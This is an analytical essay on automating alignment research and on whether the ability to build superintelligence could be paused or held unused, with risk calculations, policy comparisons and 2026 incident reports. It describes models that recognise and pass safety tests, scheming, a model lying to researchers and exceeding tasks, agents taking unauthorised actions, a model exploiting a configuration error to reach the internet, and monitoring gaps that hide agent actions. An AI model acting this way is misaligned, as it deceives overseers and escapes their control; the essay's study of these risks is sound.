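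Bowkis and colleagues are especially concerned about evidence that shares a hidden flaw. Suppose five tests each have a 20% chance of missing a misaligned system. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is only 0.03%. If half of each test's misses instead come from one flaw common to all five, perhaps because copies of the same model designed them, that chance rises to about 10%. A human team can share a flaw too, though its members usually differ more than copies of one model do.

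Errors can also build up over generations. If each generation has a 95% chance of correctly aligning the next, the chance that ten in a row succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust. Whether they are right depends on whether AI first becomes able to solve the problem or to deceive the people checking the solution, and nobody knows which will happen first. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about part of the work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he argues that much alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. But he warns that very capable help may come too late, when AI is already improving quickly and is more likely to be scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals).

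People can use some results without trusting the system that produced them. For example, a simple program can check a formal proof. But someone still has to decide whether the proven statement means that the system is safe. Automated research therefore seems most useful for the parts of alignment that people can check, and it is uncertain how much of the problem those parts cover. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith says that at every stage, AI's contribution to safety must either outpace or restrain its contribution to capability. If people need longer to check the research than AI needs to produce a more capable successor, the only option is to restrain AI's contribution to capability.

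### What a pause would cost

A pause would prevent developers from training more capable models but could leave researchers free to use the existing ones. It would hinder some subfields of safety research much more than others.

Without more capable systems, theorists would lose almost nothing except the help of better AI assistants. Interpretability researchers would lose little for years, because they are far from understanding the models they already have. They might even benefit, since their methods for explaining a model would not become outdated as quickly.

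During a pause, people who evaluate models would have no new abilities to discover and fewer to worry about. They could run months-long tests on existing models, which developers now tend to skip because a successor arrives first. The disadvantage would come when the pause ended and they had to test a more capable system with methods they had tried only on weaker ones.

A lack of more capable systems would hinder research on control and scalable oversight more. Researchers can't test safeguards against a model more cunning than those available, and they can't fully test how people would supervise a superintelligence without one. They can use substitutes, such as having a weak model supervise a stronger one. But the agents' best method failed on Claude Sonnet 4, which shows that results from small models may not carry over.

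Without more capable systems, automated research would lose the gains from better agents. It could still expand a great deal, because the agents that outperformed human researchers in August 2026 already exist, and chips no longer needed for training could run many more of them. The agents also have to retrain the models they are trying to fix. A ban on all further training of frontier models would stop that work on the models where it matters most, so a legislature that wanted safety research to continue would need to allow small amounts of retraining under supervision.

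## Whether the ability to build superintelligence could be held without being used

If safety researchers need capable systems but launching one could kill everyone, an obvious compromise is to learn how to build a superintelligence and then wait. Society could keep only the knowledge, or it could build the system and keep it isolated. The best-developed argument for waiting, from Bostrom's 2026 paper, is mostly about a system that already exists.

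### Fast to the capability, then a pause

The later models in the paper drop the assumption that safety research advances at a steady rate. Phase 1 lasts until somebody could deploy AGI, which Bostrom does not distinguish sharply from superintelligence. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before large-scale deployment.

In Phase 1, researchers can study only weaker systems, because nobody knows which design will succeed. Once the real system exists, they can run it under tight restrictions, raise its capabilities slowly while looking for faults, and use its own abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom calls this gain a "safety windfall" and expects it to fade as researchers solve the easier problems. He divides Phase 2 into four parts:

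- 2a, weeks to months of very rapid progress
- 2b, about a year of fast progress
- 2c, several years at roughly the speed of Phase 1
- 2d, very slow progress from then on, mostly through fundamental research or new designs.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% when the system becomes available. It halves in the first four months, halves again over the next year, and then falls at the earlier rate of *k* = 0.1. After 16 months it is 12.5%, a reduction that would have taken almost 14 years at the earlier rate. In the basic timing model, waiting at that rate stops paying for people now alive once the risk is below about 19%, so they should launch after 16 months. (These figures, and the other worked figures below, are new calculations.)

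In most of Bostrom's own scenarios, the best choice is to pause for months or a few years. In several, it is also best to hurry through Phase 1 to reach the windfall sooner. In one case, AGI would take five years by default, but the best launch date is only 1.3 years away.

The pause is short partly because the paper counts only people alive today. If future generations count fully, and the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year as before, the best policy in the example is to wait about another 25 years. Keeping a superintelligence unused for that long is much harder than keeping it unused for 16 months.

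### Testing during the pause

In another version of the model, nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is. The risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, which average 50%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with risk *r* fails with probability *r*. By the first test, the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers that estimate to 24%, and a fail raises it to 64%. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to keep working if it keeps failing.

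This assumes that more dangerous systems fail more often. If the three most dangerous of the seven recognised the test and always passed it, a pass would leave the average at about 41%, so the test would be useless.

Developers already face a mild form of this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safety tests on its flagship model. Six days after publishing it, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not prove the model is reliable in all settings, and that readers should also consider the findings on whether the model can recognise a test. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model stayed within its instructions more reliably than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) was harder to monitor. If that trend continues, having the real system to study may help less than Bostrom expects.

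### Hurrying towards a pause that may not happen

Moving fast in Phase 1 is worthwhile only if the pause follows. Suppose developers could have the system now, with a 50% risk, or in five years, when ordinary safety research would have cut the risk to 30%. Either way, a 16-month pause would cut the remaining risk by three-quarters. The table shows the expected years of life for people now alive.

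| | With the pause | Without the pause |
|---|---|---|
| System available now | 1,186 (risk 12.5%) | 700 (risk 50%) |
| System available in five years | 1,110 (risk 7.6%) | 866 (risk 30%) |

Hurrying is better if the pause is certain. If the pause is equally likely on both paths, hurrying is better only when the pause has more than about a 69% chance of happening. Someone who doubts that companies would stop should therefore prefer the slower path, even if only the interests of people now alive matter. Häggström calls the paper an argument for accelerationism. Bostrom recommends both a rush and a pause, but competition already produces the rush, and nobody has secured the pause.

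### Pauses that do harm

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Badly written rules may produce paperwork without reducing risk. Work may move to less careful countries, into secret projects or, if the rules exempt national security, to the armed forces. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance explosively when it ends. A temporary halt may also become permanent, for example if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting.

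He most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but it is more likely to become bureaucratic or militarised, or to outlast its purpose. An international prohibition could avoid some of the military dangers if it covered everyone and inspectors could verify it. But it carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because nobody could continue development elsewhere. He sees more promise in a limited agreement, such as the United States and China suspending large training runs for a fixed time and letting inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

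Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these harms is, so his list is a reason to design a pause carefully, but it can't show that not pausing would be safer.

### Theft, rivals and money

A thief can copy a model's weights without depriving the owner of them. If the yearly chance of theft is 5%, the chance over a 16-month pause is about 7%, but over 25 years it is 72%. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier launches than would be best for humanity. A selfish thief might therefore launch a stolen system well before its owner would have considered it safe.

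Rivals may also catch up without stealing anything. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China joined but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. In the example above, a six-month pause would leave the risk at about 22%, almost twice as high as after 16 months.

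Waiting is also expensive. If a company has spent $50 billion on a system and pays 10% a year for its capital, leaving the system idle for 16 months costs nearly $7 billion, not counting lost sales. A government could cover that cost. Without such help, managers would be tempted to use the system inside the company, where it could cover its costs without customers or the public knowing.

Internal use could also shorten the interval. In Bostrom's model, researchers work on making one system safer, but if that system designs a successor every month, they would face four new systems in the four months when they were supposed to learn the most. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* argues that Astra's successor can be trained largely within a week, and that pauses in training will achieve little if so little training is enough to get a generation ahead. This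 is a critic's reading of a few disclosures, and one quick update does not show that every later generation will come as fast.

Scher and colleagues would stop much earlier, because a developer that plans to stop at the threshold might recognise it only after crossing it.

### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that people can hold a devastating ability for decades without using it. No state has used one in war since August 1945, although nine now have them. Fear of retaliation can't be the only reason, because the United States was the only state with nuclear weapons until 1949 and did not use them again in that time. A reader commenting on *AI pause will likely backfire* adds that states have mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating a totalitarian world government, which critics often say a pause on AI would need.

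The record is less reassuring in other ways. The United States, the first country able to build nuclear weapons, bombed Hiroshima three weeks after its first nuclear test. A long peace also doesn't prove that the danger was small. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for the 81 years since 1945 would still have been 44%.

The comparison fails mainly because a nuclear weapon is useful even in storage. Missiles in silos deter a state's enemies every day, whereas a superintelligence that nobody runs cures no diseases and earns no money, so its owners would have a constant reason to switch it on. A stored warhead also has no goals, whereas a misaligned system might try to escape when researchers run it to study it.

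Japan is a closer parallel to keeping only the recipe. It has the expertise and several tonnes of separated plutonium, and could probably build a bomb fairly quickly, but has not. American protection reduces its need for a bomb, and international inspectors account for its plutonium. Chips would be the only comparable physical ingredient in a recipe for superintelligence.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would create a similar situation, since it lets countries keep their chips under supervision. They admit that a country that broke the agreement might build a superintelligence quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would lose much of the AI they already use. Keeping only the knowledge of how to build a superintelligence would probably be more stable than keeping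 a finished system, but it would forgo the safety windfall, which requires a real system to study.

### What companies withheld in 2026

OpenAI's rules class a model's hacking ability as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that the rules require safeguards even during development, and call for development to stop until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

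On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model. It planned to sell the model soon, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that only a group of testers would be able to use it for advanced cybersecurity work at first, followed by more defenders. OpenAI planned these limits because attackers could use the same abilities, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains. For the same reason, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and its monitoring system can interrupt suspicious activity.

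OpenAI was thus withholding an ability inside a product it was selling, so the restriction depends on the safeguards working. By late October, it had also released GPT-6.1 Terra, another Critical model, to paying ChatGPT subscribers, and had set the developer price at half that of the previous Terra. Terra has the same protections as Astra, so its release is not supposed to let anyone use it to attack a hospital. But within eight weeks, a level of ability that had been new and exceptional was in a cheap product that OpenAI recommends for jobs such as processing invoices.

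OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, looks more like real restraint. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model disregarded instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI released an improved version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The release came days before OpenAI's rival Anthropic was due to list on the stock market, and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

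This shows that a company under heavy commercial pressure can hold back a finished model. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, so OpenAI had a business reason to wait. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and only safety researchers feared. The wait also lasted less than two months, and OpenAI decided for itself when to end it.

Anthropic weakened its promise to pause before it had to keep it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, the company dropped that commitment and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Bostrom also finds a company's own pause attractive when it has a lead, but he writes that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a small number of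 months. With leads that small, the new policy might never require a pause.

### Harm before deployment

OpenAI was testing the agents involved in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, and no customer was using them. OpenAI later said, based on retrospective tests, that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident. If so, the agents were more dangerous during testing than they would have been after release, because developers often remove safeguards to find out what a model can do.

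There have been other such cases. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*, a summary of a Live Science article, reports that in 10 of 122 runs of cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took real actions that the researchers had not authorised. The institute said that some tasks were difficult or impossible to complete as intended, and that some agents responded by going outside the permitted limits. A better test might have prevented some of these actions, but nobody can design a perfect test for a system whose abilities they do not yet know.

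In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped training its most capable models and, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*, stopped using them internally. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October without giving the models internet access.

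Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

These systems were far weaker than a superintelligence, and nobody has reported any deaths. But the incidents undermine the idea of a safe interval between building a superintelligence and using it. To gain the safety windfall, researchers have to run the system, give it tasks and let it help with their work, all of which are kinds of use. A pause before deployment could still protect the public from some dangers, such as misuse by customers, but would do little against a system that could escape from the laboratory.

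### What would license use

Anyone who wants to leave the ability unused temporarily has to say what would end the wait. The answer differs among the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, and the method for assessing understanding that Barrett and colleagues proposed in August 2026.

| Proposal | Who judges | On what evidence | Could people meet it without building a superintelligence? |
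|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Statement | Scientists and the public | Unspecified | Yes, if theory and weaker systems convinced them |
| Scher and colleagues | Governments, initially led by the United States and China | Years of successful alignment research and controls on misuse | Probably, though the evidence would be indirect |
| Barrett and colleagues | The decision-maker, open to challenge by auditors | A documented safety argument and tests of the decision-maker's understanding | For a decision to train, perhaps; for a decision to deploy, no |

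The Statement calls for scientific consensus that superintelligence *will* be built safely, so scientists have to agree before anyone builds it. It does not specify who decides when they agree. If 80% of alignment researchers were satisfied but the rest expected extinction, supporters and opponents of building superintelligence could both cite the Statement in their favor.

Scher and colleagues give more detail but leave the exact conditions open. Governments might wait until the alignment field had been solving problems for years and there was an established consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence. They might also wait for strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring, and they might want solutions to mass unemployment and concentrated power. But a good record with weaker systems would not test for problems that appear only in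 more advanced ones.

They also recognise that governments may not wait for the conditions. If leaders feared that a secret project was about to succeed, they might abandon the agreement and build a superintelligence themselves, whatever alignment researchers thought.

Barrett and colleagues worry that AI can now produce convincing safety documents that nobody involved understands. Their method requires a decision-maker to understand the decision, why it is framed that way, the system in its surroundings, and the argument that the system is safe. For example, someone might understand a system perfectly but frame the decision as whether to launch it this month or next, and so never consider cancelling it.

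A document called the Understanding Basis sets out whether the safety argument is logically sound, rests on facts, uses simplifications that are accurate enough, and fits what outside sources report. The decision-maker then writes a personal statement claiming to understand enough to decide, lists what they do not understand, and says whether it matters. Assessors can test whether the person can explain each of the four subjects, reason about it, predict the effects of a change, challenge it, and revise their view.

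Barrett and colleagues tried the method on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and on a fictional robot company that wanted an AI agent to write its safety-critical code. They devised the tests of personal understanding, but nobody has taken them, so it is unknown whether an executive who had only memorised the answers could pass.

The method would be useful even if every decision-maker passed, because it would expose which parts of a safety argument nobody understood. However, it does not determine how much risk is acceptable. A chief executive could understand that a launch had a 10% chance of killing everyone and still approve it. The method therefore needs a separate limit on risk and someone with the authority to refuse a launch.

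It also can't supply evidence about a superintelligence's behaviour before anyone has built one. Barrett and colleagues suggest that it may be useful just to recognise that nobody can understand a highly advanced AI. Someone deciding whether to train one would then have a reason to refuse.

A government could divide the licence into steps, with separate permission to train a system, run it in isolation, use it for research and release it. Each step would provide evidence for the next, and the government could still refuse permission after the system existed. But permission to train would matter most, because a system capable of escaping might do so in its first test. OpenAI partly recognises this by requiring safeguards during development, but it writes that rule, decides whether it has complied, and profits if it decides that it has.
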